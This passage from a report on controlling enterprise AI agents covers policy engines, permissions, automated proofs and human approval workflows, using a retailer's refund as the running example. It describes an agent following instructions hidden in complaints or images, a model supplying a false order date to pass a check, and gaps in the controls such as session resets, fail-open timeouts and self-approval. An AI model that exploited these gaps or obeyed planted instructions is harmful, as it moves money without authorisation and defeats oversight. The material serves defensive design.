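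林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, described what appears to be the same feature four days later. An administrator defines an identity template. When an agent starts, AWS compares the agent's environment with the template and issues a credential if they match. The credential follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, which Google's agent identities also use. It is either a signed token that lasts at most an hour or a certificate that lasts 12 hours unless the administrator sets a shorter time. The preview works with AgentCore and Amazon EKS, which runs software in containers.

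A short token lifetime, such as one hour, limits how long a thief can use a stolen token but not what the thief can do in that time. KBY Technologies notes that an agent with a broad role can do everything the role allows, whatever identity the agent carries. On December 2, KBY Technologies was also unsure how the new identities would relate to the IAM roles that companies already use.

### Narrowing a role for one task

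An agent on AgentCore runs with an execution role, an AWS role that a developer or administrator chooses when setting up the agent. The role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the AgentCore settings cannot reduce them for a single request, according to AWS.

The agent's code can get around this by requesting temporary credentials with a session policy, which is an extra limit for one task. The agent can then do only what both the role and the session policy permit:

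*effective permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy*

A session policy can limit the permissions an agent gets from its role but can't add to them. Suppose the role permits reading orders and issuing refunds, and the session policy for a lookup permits reading orders and stock levels. During the lookup, the agent can read orders, but it can't issue refunds, because the session policy doesn't permit it, or read stock levels, because the role doesn't permit it.

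A developer has to write this restriction into the agent's code for each tool, and if they forget, the tool runs with the full execution role. AWS therefore suggests giving that role little more than permission to write logs and request narrower credentials. A security team can also attach a permission boundary, which caps a role's permissions even if a developer later grants it more.

### Harm within the permissions

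These controls all check whether an account may take a type of action on a type of record, but not whether a particular action is a good idea.

AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and lists four ways an agent might go wrong. At the retailer, all four could lead to improper refunds made through a valid account and within its permissions. The agent might misread "could I get a refund if it breaks?" as a request, wrongly conclude from two similar orders that a customer paid twice, or follow an instruction hidden in a complaint. An attacker might also tamper with an MCP server that the agent uses, and issue refunds with the agent's credentials.

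Limiting an agent to the access of the person it acts for is a weaker control than it sounds. Companies often give employees broad permissions because they trust them to use judgment. A clerk who is allowed to refund any order might refund 20 in a day, and would ask someone if the hundredth request of the morning looked like the first. An agent with the same permission can issue thousands of refunds before anyone checks.

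AWS suggests that administrators consider both what an agent needs for its work and how much harm it could do if it acted outside its purpose. For example, if the retailer has 10,000 refundable orders averaging $80, an agent that may refund any of them could give away $800,000, even if it normally refunds $3,000 a day. Restricting the agent to orders from the last 30 days might cut that figure by more than half without affecting most customers. A cap on each refund would reduce it further, but administrators often can't set one through ordinary permissions.

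Agents also tend to accumulate permissions, because developers add them as an agent gains tools and seldom remove the old ones. An agent that began by reading orders may end up able to delete them. AWS recommends regular reviews to find permissions that an agent no longer needs.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

"An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," said Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, as quoted in *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026). Permissions apply whatever the model decides, unlike plain-language instructions, which affect only the plan. For example, if the agent's account may not refund orders older than 30 days, the payment service rejects any attempt to do so.

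Vendors blur this difference by calling both guardrails. Salesforce's best-practice guide describes guardrails as natural-language instructions that set an agent's operational boundaries. In its partner-portal example, one such instruction lets the agent tell a partner that the commission rate for a tier is 15%, but forbids it to estimate the commission on a particular deal. In Salesforce's demonstration, the agent declined to estimate the commission and offered to open a case.

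Salesforce tells administrators to run each test many times because an agent can answer the same question differently, but testing can only show that failures are uncommon. An agent that broke a rule in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests (0.97 to the power of 100). Those tests also wouldn't include a partner who keeps rewording a request until the agent breaks the rule.

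No permission could enforce the commission rule exactly. The agent needs the 15% rate to answer the questions it is meant to answer, and once the partner supplies the size of the deal, it can calculate the commission. Removing the rates from the material the agent can read would also stop it from answering those questions. An instruction may be enough if a wrong estimate would only be embarrassing, but if the partner could hold the company to the figure, the agent probably shouldn't discuss commissions at all.

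## How do policy engines outside the model decide on each tool call?

Permissions can keep the retailer's complaints agent out of the payroll files, but they usually can't cap a refund at $500. A policy engine can, because it reads the values in each tool call before the call runs. AWS publishes the full text of a refund rule for its engine, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Security and compliance teams can write rules without changing any agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's documentation pages on Policy are undated.

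### Why the check is outside the agent

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor and not make it responsible for enforcing its own limits. A company can instead check the model's tool calls at the point where other software carries them out.

A developer could write the same check into the refund tool. AWS concedes that this is more robust than instructing the model, but argues that such checks become hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. That argument is fair for a company with 50 tools but weaker for a retailer with a single refund service. A check inside the refund tool also covers calls that bypass the gateway.

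### From tool call to decision

Suppose a clerk signs in and asks the agent to refund $300. On AgentCore, the steps are:

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it can use. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would always refuse, so the model never learns that the tool exists.
2. The model chooses the refund tool, and the agent sends the tool call to the gateway.
3. The gateway intercepts the call and passes it to the policy engine.
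4. The engine compares the call with every policy and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. The gateway forwards an allowed call to the refund tool. If the engine denies the call, the agent gets an error instead.

The engine describes each call in four parts:

| Part | Meaning | The clerk's request |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The clerk, identified by a sign-in token |
| Action | Which tool the agent wants to use | The refund tool |
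| Resource | Where the tool is | The retailer's gateway |
| Context | The values in the call | The order number and the amount, 300 |

Developers and administrators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access rules. Each policy either permits or forbids calls that meet its conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine combines them:

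*allow = at least one permit matches, and no forbid matches*

The engine denies a call by default if no policy matches it. The order of the policies and the agent's earlier actions don't affect the result, so the same call always gets the same result unless a policy refers to the current time.

### Running AWS's refund rule

AWS's example requires that only a user called John can process refunds and that refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The Cedar policy below these requirements permits a refund when the username is John and the amount is less than 500.

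| Tool call | Does the permit match? | Result | What the requirements call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| John refunds $499 | Yes | Allowed | Allow |
| John refunds $500 | No | Denied | Allow |
| John refunds $450 twice on one order | Yes, both times | Both allowed, $900 in total | Unclear |
| Another user refunds $20 | No | Denied | Deny |

The engine denies the $500 refund because the permit doesn't match it and the default is to deny, not because any policy forbids it. The engine enforces the policy as written, which in this case differs slightly from what its author intended.

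This mistake is relatively safe because a manager can still issue the refund by hand. In a forbid policy, the same mistake would let a call through. If the retailer wanted to forbid refunds of $500 or more but wrote "more than 500", the ban would not cover a $500 refund.

AWS's page states the limit as "$500 or less", but right after the policy it correctly describes the policy as covering amounts less than $500. The mismatch is easy to miss, and a developer can fix the policy by changing "<" to "<=". The policy's limit also has no unit, so if a refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 500 means $5.

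The two $450 refunds are a different problem, which changing the limit would not fix. Cedar evaluates each call separately, and each refund is under the limit. The retailer may not have decided whether the limit applies per refund, per order or per customer.

### Which values can the engine trust?

AWS's explanation of why it chose Cedar includes a bulk-discount policy that depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from the sign-in token, so the model can't alter it. The model does write the order size in the tool call, but AWS argues that the engine will still reject unexpected values.

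This works for a refund amount, because the amount the engine checks is also the amount the tool pays. It works less well for facts. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it takes from the tool call. If the model gives last week's date for a two-year-old order, the refund will pass this check.

The refund tool could prevent this by looking up the date itself. In general, a policy that tests a value supplied by the model is reliable only if the tool acts on that value or checks it.

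### When permits and forbids conflict

Because a forbid always overrides a permit, a badly written forbid can cancel a permit entirely. In one of AWS's examples, a permit allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid blocks everything the permit allows, so gold customers get no refunds. The forbid may have been meant to block refunds over $500.

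The same principle is useful in an emergency, because an administrator who finds bad refunds can forbid the refund tool outright and no existing permit will override that. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a policy change takes effect within a few seconds, whereas a change to a Microsoft data policy can take an hour or more.

Default deny is also easy to undo with one broad permit. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of an insurer that wants to keep policyholders from seeing a summary of all claims. The insurer first writes a policy that permits every tool on the gateway, then one that forbids the summary. AWS notes that with the first policy alone, any authenticated user can call any tool.

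The insurer now effectively allows every tool call by default. If a developer adds a refund tool to that gateway, every signed-in user can call it until someone writes another forbid rule. Permit rules that name each tool take more work to write, but forgetting to permit a tool only causes an inconvenience.

### Drafting policies in plain English

An administrator who doesn't know Cedar can describe a rule in English. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* and the company's article on Cedar describe how the service turns the description into a policy:

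1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. Software compares the draft with the gateway's tool descriptions, to confirm that the tools and inputs it mentions exist.
3. An analysis program converts the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical faults.
4. The findings guide corrections to the draft.

This is automated reasoning, which uses logic to prove what is true in every possible case without testing each one. It can find a policy that never matches, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". It can also find a policy that always matches, such as one that requires an order to contain either at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

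When someone attaches policies to a gateway, the analysis checks the whole set for conflicts, which should catch the gold customers' problem. If it finds an error, the operation fails and the author gets an explanation. But authors can bypass such checks. For example, AWS's sample command for creating a content filter includes a setting to ignore all findings.

None of this would catch the $500 mistake, because "less than 500" is a logical condition that matches some refunds and not others. To find the error, software would have to compare the condition with what the retailer wanted, and the only record of that is the English sentence the model has already translated.

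The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy, which helps catch edits that unexpectedly loosen it. In AWS's example, bulk discounts exclude limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter, but it now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version did not. The program labels the new version "more permissive".

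An administrator should still test each limit at its edge. For the refund rule, that means sending calls for $499, $500 and $501 and comparing the results with the written requirement.

### Log-only and enforcing modes

Administrators can test policies on real traffic without blocking any calls. In AgentCore, they can separately set the whole engine on a gateway and each policy to either enforce decisions or only log them. A policy blocks calls only when both it and the engine are set to enforce.

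The engine's switch takes precedence, so the refund cap can be active without blocking anything. The labels make this harder to notice. In AWS's sample list of policies, a violence filter has the status "ACTIVE" but a log-only enforcement mode, so an administrator who reads only the status would think it was blocking content.

For each log-only policy, AWS counts the requests on which the policy would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, switching the policy on won't disrupt current work. But the policy may still miss requests it should catch, such as large refunds, if nobody made one during that period.

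AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test policies in log-only mode before enforcing them. That is good advice for a policy that might unexpectedly block legitimate work. But the retailer would do better to enforce a simple refund cap from the start, because a few weeks of log-only testing would leave refunds uncapped during that time.

### Order and running totals

The engine needs a record of the first $450 refund to stop the second. AWS built a second language, Dogwood, for this purpose and recently released it as open source, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026). Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but a Dogwood policy can refer to earlier events as well as to the current call.

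On AgentCore, the engine records a request when it authorizes a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when it denies a call or the tool fails.

One use is to enforce an order of steps. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent can sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. The retailer could apply the same rule to refunds over $500, so that an approval for order 1001 wouldn't allow a refund for order 1002.

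AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example policy that allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, so the model can't use a made-up account number. A similar policy could also prevent the false order date by requiring the date in a refund call to match the one that the order lookup returned.

The same page shows how to make an approval single-use, so that after a successful transfer the agent needs a new approval before making another. But the "approval" in this example is an ordinary balance lookup that no person sees. A Dogwood policy can establish that a certain tool ran and what it returned, but whether a person made a decision depends on the tool's design. A policy that counts two approvals also can't be used to check whether two different people gave them.

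Another use is a running total. For the retailer, the policy would be:

*deny if (refunds requested on this order in the past 24 hours, including this one) > $500*

The first $450 refund brings the total to $450, so the engine allows it. The second would bring it to $900, so the engine denies it.

A spending cap can fail if the policy adds up responses rather than requests. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the policy adds up responses, the total is still zero when all three arrive, because none has finished, so all three go through, for $6,000. Changing one word in the policy makes it add up requests instead, and the engine then denies the third transfer.

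A smaller drawback of adding up requests is that an authorized refund counts toward the total even if the payment service then rejects it. If a $300 refund fails for a technical reason, the engine would deny a second attempt because it would bring the total to $600.

More seriously, the engine counts only within one session. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session ID, and a new ID resets the total to zero. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore not a security control against a determined caller, and a limit on a total has the same weakness. At the retailer, a customer who closes the chat and opens another might well get a new session and another $450.

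The window also can't be longer than 24 hours, so refunds on Monday and Wednesday would never count toward the same total. The refund service is a better place for a limit on an order's total refunds, because it can check the retailer's record of past refunds. Dogwood is more useful for keeping an agent to the right steps within one task.

Dogwood's other drawback is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions about earlier events. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. An administrator who adds a running total to a policy therefore can't use those tools to check it for logical faults, even though such policies are the most likely to contain them.

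### What Greenlight proves and what it assumes

AWS Greenlight, which AWS announced in preview on December 1, 2026, applies automated reasoning to sequences of tool calls. Mzekandaba reported that Garman said a lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents into production. AWS offers mathematical proof as the remedy.

A language model drafts policies from materials the company selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between policies and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. According to Pogorelec, Greenlight sends the approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for running agents.

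On AgentCore, then, Greenlight doesn't add another checkpoint. It helps a company write better policies for the one that is already there.

A proof that a policy holds covers every scenario in a mathematical description of the system, and it applies to the real system only as far as that description is accurate. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) gives AWS's view that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any. This account is misleading, because a proof doesn't generalize from one scenario.

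Within those bounds, a proof is much stronger than a test. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research, says that Greenlight searches every possible sequence of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. If the retailer requires approval to refund more than $500 in total on an order, this search should find the pair of $450 refunds before any customer does. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email to outside addresses.

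AWS's documentation is candid about what the proofs assume, according to Dickson. The main assumptions are:

- **The tools tell the truth.** If an identity check returns "verified" for the wrong person, the proof doesn't cover the mistake. The stranger who asks for someone else's $900 would get it without breaking any rule.
- **The policies contain the facts they need.** Greenlight doesn't know who is a manager unless a policy or a tool call supplies that information. A policy written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
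- **The agent uses the gateway that Greenlight examined.** The analysis covers a particular gateway and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different one.

Some questions also have no conclusive answer, because the analysis can neither prove nor disprove that a rule holds.

The translation from English is probably the weakest point. If a model turned "$500 or less" into "less than 500", Greenlight could prove that no agent ever breaks the mistranslated rule. Dickson said that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, who work at a software verification company, make the same point about proofs of computer code in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying what the software should do.

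Many company policies can't be translated into rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, told CBINEWS that a finance department can set a refund limit, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Bellamkonda also wondered what happens when an agent tries something for which nobody wrote a rule. Default deny stops the agent from using a tool that nobody approved, but a broad permit would still let through an unforeseen use of an approved tool.

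Dickson advises companies to run new rules in log-only mode first, name an owner for each rule, and treat every assumption in a proof as something they still have to check. Until a company has reason to trust the rules, Dickson would keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight, but in its first week of preview there was no public record of how well it works in practice.

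### Checks that depend on a model

AgentCore's policies are less purely mathematical than AWS's marketing suggests, because their decisions can depend on estimates. Since June 2026, a policy can include a check by Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter for harmful content and sensitive information, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026). For some kinds of content, the filter returns an estimated confidence score, which the policy compares with a fixed threshold such as 0.7.

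If the threshold is too low, the policy blocks ordinary complaints from angry customers, and if the threshold is too high, the policy lets real threats through. AWS suggests logging scores for days or weeks, having people label a sample of the messages, and choosing the threshold whose mistakes are most acceptable.

Google's Agent Gateway, in private preview in April 2026, also combines fixed access rules with model-based checks. A model interprets its semantic governance policies, and Model Armor, a Google service that screens text for hidden instructions and sensitive data, relies largely on models too.

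| Check | What decides | A use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore policy in Cedar | A fixed rule | Refuse refunds over $500 |
| AgentCore policy with Guardrails | A model's score and a fixed threshold | Refuse messages that score above 0.7 for violence |
| Google access rule | A fixed rule | Keep the marketing agent off the payment server |
| Google semantic governance policy | A model | Refuse refunds that don't fit the complaint |
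| Google Model Armor | Mostly models | Catch a hidden instruction in a complaint |

AWS and Google both let administrators write rules in English. AWS uses a model to translate each rule into a Cedar policy once, and people can then read and test that policy. With Google's semantic policies, a model interprets the rule on every call. The AWS approach is better for a $500 limit, because an administrator can find a translation error and correct it permanently. The Google approach can handle rules that nobody could write in Cedar, such as "refuse refunds that don't fit the complaint", but it applies them less consistently.

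### Run-time checks at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow

Before an agent runs a tool, Copilot Studio can send the planned call and details of the conversation to an outside security service that the administrator has connected, such as Microsoft Defender, and the service replies with "allow" or "block". Microsoft introduced this check in preview in September 2025.

Microsoft designed this check mainly to detect attacks. An ordinary $900 refund doesn't look like an attack, so a threat detector would probably allow it. The retailer could enforce a $500 limit by connecting its own service, which its developers would have to build and run.

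In April 2026, Microsoft also released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. Dickson compares it with AgentCore Policy because both check an agent's actions from outside the agent. The toolkit is for developers and is not a setting in Copilot Studio, so it doesn't help a maker in customer service who doesn't know about it.

Agentforce also uses a fixed rule to keep an action unavailable until the customer is verified. Such rules suit facts that the platform has before the model chooses a tool. The model supplies the refund amount when it makes the call, so a limit on that amount has to go in the action's own code.

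Salesforce and ServiceNow also have an older control, called a validation rule in Salesforce and a business rule in ServiceNow. Either can reject a change to a record, such as a credit limit above $10,000, whether an employee or an agent makes it. But these rules act on records inside the platform, so if an agent calls an outside payment service directly, the money can move before any record change triggers the rule.

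### What happens when the checker doesn't answer?

When a policy engine or security service is slow or unavailable, the platform must either refuse the tool call (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business software, documents a gateway policy that sends messages between agents to Bedrock Guardrails. The gateway waits five seconds for an answer by default, and an administrator can set the wait to between one and 30 seconds. If no answer arrives in time, the gateway rejects the message. An administrator can choose to let messages through instead, and the gateway then logs each failure.

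Microsoft made the opposite choice when it introduced Copilot Studio's outside check. By default, the agent went ahead with the tool call if the security service didn't answer within one second. A service that needed 1.2 seconds to recognize a fraudulent refund would have been too late to stop it. Allowing calls after a timeout also gives an attacker a reason to overload the security service.

AWS's *Errors* lists codes for denied requests, too many requests and internal failures, but gives no rule for a policy check that times out. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes testing an existing gateway with a policy engine attached during the preview. A request for the list of tools returned an error saying that policy evaluation had failed, which was different from the ordinary message for a denied call.

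In that case the gateway failed closed, since it returned an error instead of the tools. AgentCore also rejects a request that lacks a session ID if the engine has any Dogwood policy about earlier events. Both examples suggest failing closed, but neither shows what happens when a check is slow. For Google's gateway, slow checks matter most with semantic policies, because a model usually takes longer than a fixed rule to evaluate a call.

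Failing closed is the better choice for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour for $900 more easily than the retailer can get it back. It would be a poor choice for an agent that passes reports of gas leaks to an emergency crew, because refusing a tool call could do far more harm than letting it through unchecked. A company can find out how its own platform behaves by disconnecting the checker in a test environment, asking the agent for a refund and seeing whether the call reaches the payment service.

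## How does an approval step hold an agent until a person decides?

A policy engine can only allow or deny a tool call, and it must do so immediately. For a $900 refund, the retailer may want an approval step, which holds the call until a supervisor has looked at the order. The wait could last minutes or days.

### Confirming is not approving

Vendors use the phrase "human in the loop" for two different controls. Workato, which sells a competing agent platform, separates them well in *User confirmation*, where the user confirms the details of a request and a manager then decides whether to approve it.

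Confirmation catches misunderstandings. If the model picked the wrong order or wrote 9,000 instead of 900, the person who made the request is best placed to notice. But confirmation doesn't protect against that person, because a clerk who requests a dishonest refund will also confirm it.

Approval by someone else applies separation of duties, an old accounting principle under which nobody can both start a payment and release it. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice.

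Approval provides a separate check only if the approver and the requester are different people, and the software may not verify that they are. In a Microsoft training exercise, *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, the learner submits a €343 claim for a team meal and then approves it from the same inbox. This shortcut is reasonable in a lab, but nothing in the flow prevents it. In a real flow, the maker would have to make the flow look up the requester's manager or reject an approver who is also the requester.

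Separation of duties also fails if the requester can edit the workflow. According to Microsoft's *Combining Agent Flows with Agents*, anyone who becomes an editor of an agent also gets access to the flows it uses. A clerk with that access might replace the supervisor's address with their own.

### Confirmation features

A Microsoft roadmap entry, *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), describes a switch that a maker can set for each tool in Copilot Studio. When the agent tries to use the tool, the conversation shows the proposed action, and a person can approve it, deny it or approve it for the session. As of September 1, 2026, the entry listed the feature as in development, with release planned for that month.

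Microsoft's approval request appears in the channel where the agent is working, so the person answering will usually be the agent's user, which weakens the control. The "Approve for the session" option weakens it further, because a clerk who chooses it for a $20 refund may also be approving the $900 refund that follows.

In ServiceNow's Yokohama release, as documented in September 2025, the builder of an agent adds each tool in either supervised or autonomous mode. In supervised mode, a person reviews a significant action before it happens. This separates duties only if the reviewer is someone other than the person who asked for the action, which the documentation doesn't require. Agentforce has a similar setting that makes an action wait for the user's confirmation.

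The form that AWS shows in the middle of a tool call also goes to the user. Its older service for building agents, Amazon Bedrock Agents, offers both user confirmation and a feature called return of control. With return of control, the service passes the tool's name and inputs to the company's own application instead of carrying out the tool call itself. The application can then run the action, refuse it or ask a supervisor first. The developer has to write that logic, and there is no approval step if the application runs everything it receives.

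Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for programmers, has a tool confirmation feature. A developer can require confirmation for every use of a tool, or write a short function that requires it only in some cases, such as refunds above $500. The reply can come from another system, so a developer could route the request to a supervisor, but the routing code must check who replied. When Google introduced the feature in 2025, it was experimental and didn't work with ADK's database storage for sessions. Unless Google has since removed that restriction, the feature is poorly suited to waits of several days.

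### What happens during the wait

A request that may wait over a weekend has to survive restarts and shift changes, so it can't depend on an open chat. A workflow typically handles it like this:

1. It saves its state, including the order number, the amount and the step it has reached.
2. It sends the approver a summary and a way to answer.
3. It stops. The payment service has received nothing yet.
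4. When an answer arrives, it checks that the answer belongs to this request and comes from someone entitled to decide.
5. It loads the saved state and follows the branch for approval or for rejection.
6. If the deadline passes without an answer, it sends a reminder, tries another approver or refuses the request.

Makers can easily forget the last step, because someone always answers the approval request during testing. Power Automate, the Microsoft automation product behind Copilot Studio's flows, ends a flow after 30 days even if it is still waiting for an approval. The customer then hears nothing unless the maker has planned for this.

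Adam the Automator, a tutorial site, builds a refund workflow in which fixed rules handle low-cost decisions and a person handles the rest. If nobody answers, the workflow escalates the request. Creatio, another competing platform, treats a timeout as a refusal, according to its documentation page *Set up tool confirmation*.

Approving requests after a timeout would let them through without review whenever a supervisor went on holiday. Refusing them after a timeout protects the retailer's money but leaves the customer with a broken television. The retailer would do better to remind the supervisor after a few hours, pass the request to a colleague the next day, and refuse it only if neither responds.

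### The $900 refund on Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, approvals run inside an agent flow, a fixed sequence of steps that an agent can call as a tool. According to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, a maker can combine manual stages, which people decide, with AI stages and with conditions that compare a value with a limit. A manual stage can require an answer from every listed approver or accept the first answer. Approvers answer in Teams, Outlook or the Power Automate portal. By default, an approval moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends the process.

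In March 2026, Microsoft's documentation still labeled all of this a preview and unsuitable for production use, although a notice reposted by itelio had scheduled general availability for October 15, 2025, so a company should check the label in its own tenant.

According to Microsoft, an agent that calls a flow waits only 100 seconds for a reply, and few supervisors answer that quickly. The flow therefore has to reply to the agent before the approval begins and contact it again afterwards, which starts a new run of the agent. The flow passes the conversation's ID so that the company can match the two runs.

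Suppose the retailer's agent has no refund tool, only a tool called "request refund" that starts such a flow. The refund could then go as follows:

1. At 4:10 on Tuesday afternoon, the customer reports the cracked screen and uploads a photo. The model calls the tool with the order number, an amount of 900 and the complaint.
2. The flow looks up the order itself and confirms that the customer paid $900 and has had no refund. It replies to the agent, which tells the customer that a person will review the request.
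3. The flow compares the amount with $500. A smaller refund would go straight to payment, but this one goes to a manual stage with two supervisors, either of whom can decide.
4. Both supervisors receive the order details, the complaint and a link to the photo in Teams.
5. At 9:25 on Wednesday morning, one of them approves. The flow looks up the order again and tells the payment service to pay.
6. The flow calls the agent with the outcome, and the agent emails the customer.

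In step 5 the flow, not the agent, makes the payment. In the main example from Microsoft's documentation, the flow likewise starts the payment once finance staff have approved an expense.

Sending the decision back to the agent and letting it pay would be risky. In Microsoft's exercise, the agent learns the outcome from a text message that begins "Final outcome of the approval", and it is instructed to email the employee. That is fine for an email, but if the agent had a refund tool and an instruction to pay when such a message arrived, a customer could type the same words into the chat, and only the model's judgment would prevent the payment.

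Since May 2026, a flow can also run past the time limit and return its result to the agent when it finishes, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. This works only in environments on Microsoft's newer infrastructure. Microsoft fully supports it in Teams but not in Microsoft 365 Copilot or on the phone, and has not formally tested other channels. Email is therefore the safer way to send the decision to a customer on the retailer's website.

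### When a model gives the approval

In an AI stage, the maker writes criteria in plain language and attaches documents or images. A model returns "approve" or "reject" with a reason. Microsoft introduced these stages in preview in September 2025. According to itelio's copy of a later notice, Microsoft postponed the general release planned for October 28, 2025, without setting a new date.

An AI stage is a judged rule, not an approval step in the sense used here, because no person decides. It may err in the same way as the agent whose request it reviews. Microsoft's announcement promised fewer errors because the AI "follows your rules exactly", but the company's *FAQ for AI Approvals* warns that the AI can make wrong decisions and treat similar requests differently.

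The FAQ is also unclear about financial decisions, because Microsoft lists expense claims and invoices as typical uses but says it didn't design the feature for decisions that affect finances. Microsoft also names customer eligibility assessments as an unintended use, and deciding whether someone deserves a $900 refund is close to that. The company warns that an image or document can contain hidden instructions that override the maker's, which is a risk in the refund case because the customer supplies the photo.

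When the model can't reach a decision, the stage returns "Analysis failed". Microsoft's example is a $400 expense under instructions to approve anything below $500 and reject anything above $300. By default, an undecided request continues to the next stage as if it had been approved.

That is harmless if a person reviews the request next. But in Microsoft's main example, the next step is a condition that sends expenses above $5,000 to a manager and approves the rest. With the default routing, a $400 expense that the model couldn't assess would apparently be approved without anyone looking at it. The training exercise has the same arrangement, with a limit of €300.

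An AI rejection ends the process by default, so a customer with a broken television could lose a refund that the law requires, and no employee would know.

Microsoft recommends that financial transactions always reach a human stage. For refunds above $500, the retailer could use an AI stage to check that the photo shows a television, then send every result to a supervisor, including rejections and failures. The retailer also has to keep enough Copilot Credits, Microsoft's unit of payment for AI features, in the environment, or the approval stalls.

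### Asking for more than yes or no

A supervisor might think a scratched frame deserves a partial refund, but a yes-or-no approval gives them no way to enter an amount. Copilot Studio's separate "request for information" action pauses the flow and emails a form to chosen reviewers. The form can ask for text, a number, a date, an email address or a yes-or-no answer. Later steps can use the answers, so if the supervisor enters 450, the flow can refund $450.

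The action entered preview in November 2025. According to the version of Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* available in January 2026, only the first reply counts, requests go out only through Outlook, and they can't go to anyone outside the tenant. The retailer therefore couldn't use the form to ask an independent repair shop about the screen. By May 2026 the action also worked in Copilot Studio's newer workflows, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Request information from human review*. The designer for those workflows was due to become generally available on August 3, 2026, according to a notice reposted by itelio.

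Makers can also give the action to an agent as a tool. According to Microsoft (2025), the agent "will automatically trigger the request whenever the workflow calls for it," which means the model determines when to send it. This helps when the agent lacks a detail, but it doesn't ensure that a person reviews a refund, because if the model wrongly concludes that the refund is due, nothing prompts it to send the request. The request reliably holds the payment until a person responds only if it is a fixed step in the flow before the payment.

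### The $900 refund on AWS

In Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, the workflow can control the process from the start. An agent can handle one step and a later step can make the payment, so the agent needs no access to the payment service.

Step Functions waits by means of a task token, a long string of characters that identifies one paused step. The workflow sends the token out with the request and stays paused until other software returns it, which AWS calls a callback. For the refund:

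1. The customer's email starts the workflow, which passes the complaint to the agent. The agent looks up the order and proposes a refund of $900, with a reason.
2. The workflow compares 900 with 500 and takes the branch for large refunds.
3. It sends the proposal and a task token to an approval page that the retailer's developers have built, and pauses.
4. A supervisor signs in. The page checks that this person may approve refunds and didn't submit the request.
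5. The supervisor approves, and the page returns the token with the decision and the supervisor's name.
6. The workflow reads the decision, looks up the order again and calls the payment service.

AWS supplies the pause and the callback, and the retailer has to build the rest. This gives the retailer's developers full control but also more ways to make a mistake. For instance, the page returns the token with a command called SendTaskSuccess, which means only that the step finished, so the page might also use it to return "rejected". If the next step doesn't check for that word, the workflow makes the payment anyway.

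Step Functions checks that the token is valid and that the software returning it has permission to do so, but it doesn't check who clicked the approval link. If developers email the link without requiring a sign-in, anyone who gets hold of the email can approve the refund.

Developers also have to set the deadline. Without one, a standard workflow will wait for up to a year. AWS's cheaper "express" workflows last five minutes at most and don't support the callback.

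### Approval by another person elsewhere

Salesforce and ServiceNow had approval workflows long before they had agents. An Agentforce agent can run a flow that submits a record to an approver, and a ServiceNow flow can request approval and pause until a person decides. Salesforce's traditional approval process locks the record while approval is pending, so ordinary users can't change a refund from $90 to $900 after submitting it.

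Agentforce can also escalate a conversation to an employee, which transfers the customer but doesn't hold any action. The employee then decides whether to issue the refund, using their own permissions. Escalation is useful for an upset customer or an unclear case, but if the model decides when to escalate, it might issue the refund without escalating.

Gemini Enterprise's approval for sharing an agent is a review before publication, so it doesn't hold a particular refund.

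| Platform | Confirmation, usually by the user | Approval by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Switch for each tool (in development, September 2026) | Multistage approval in an agent flow (labeled preview, March 2026) |
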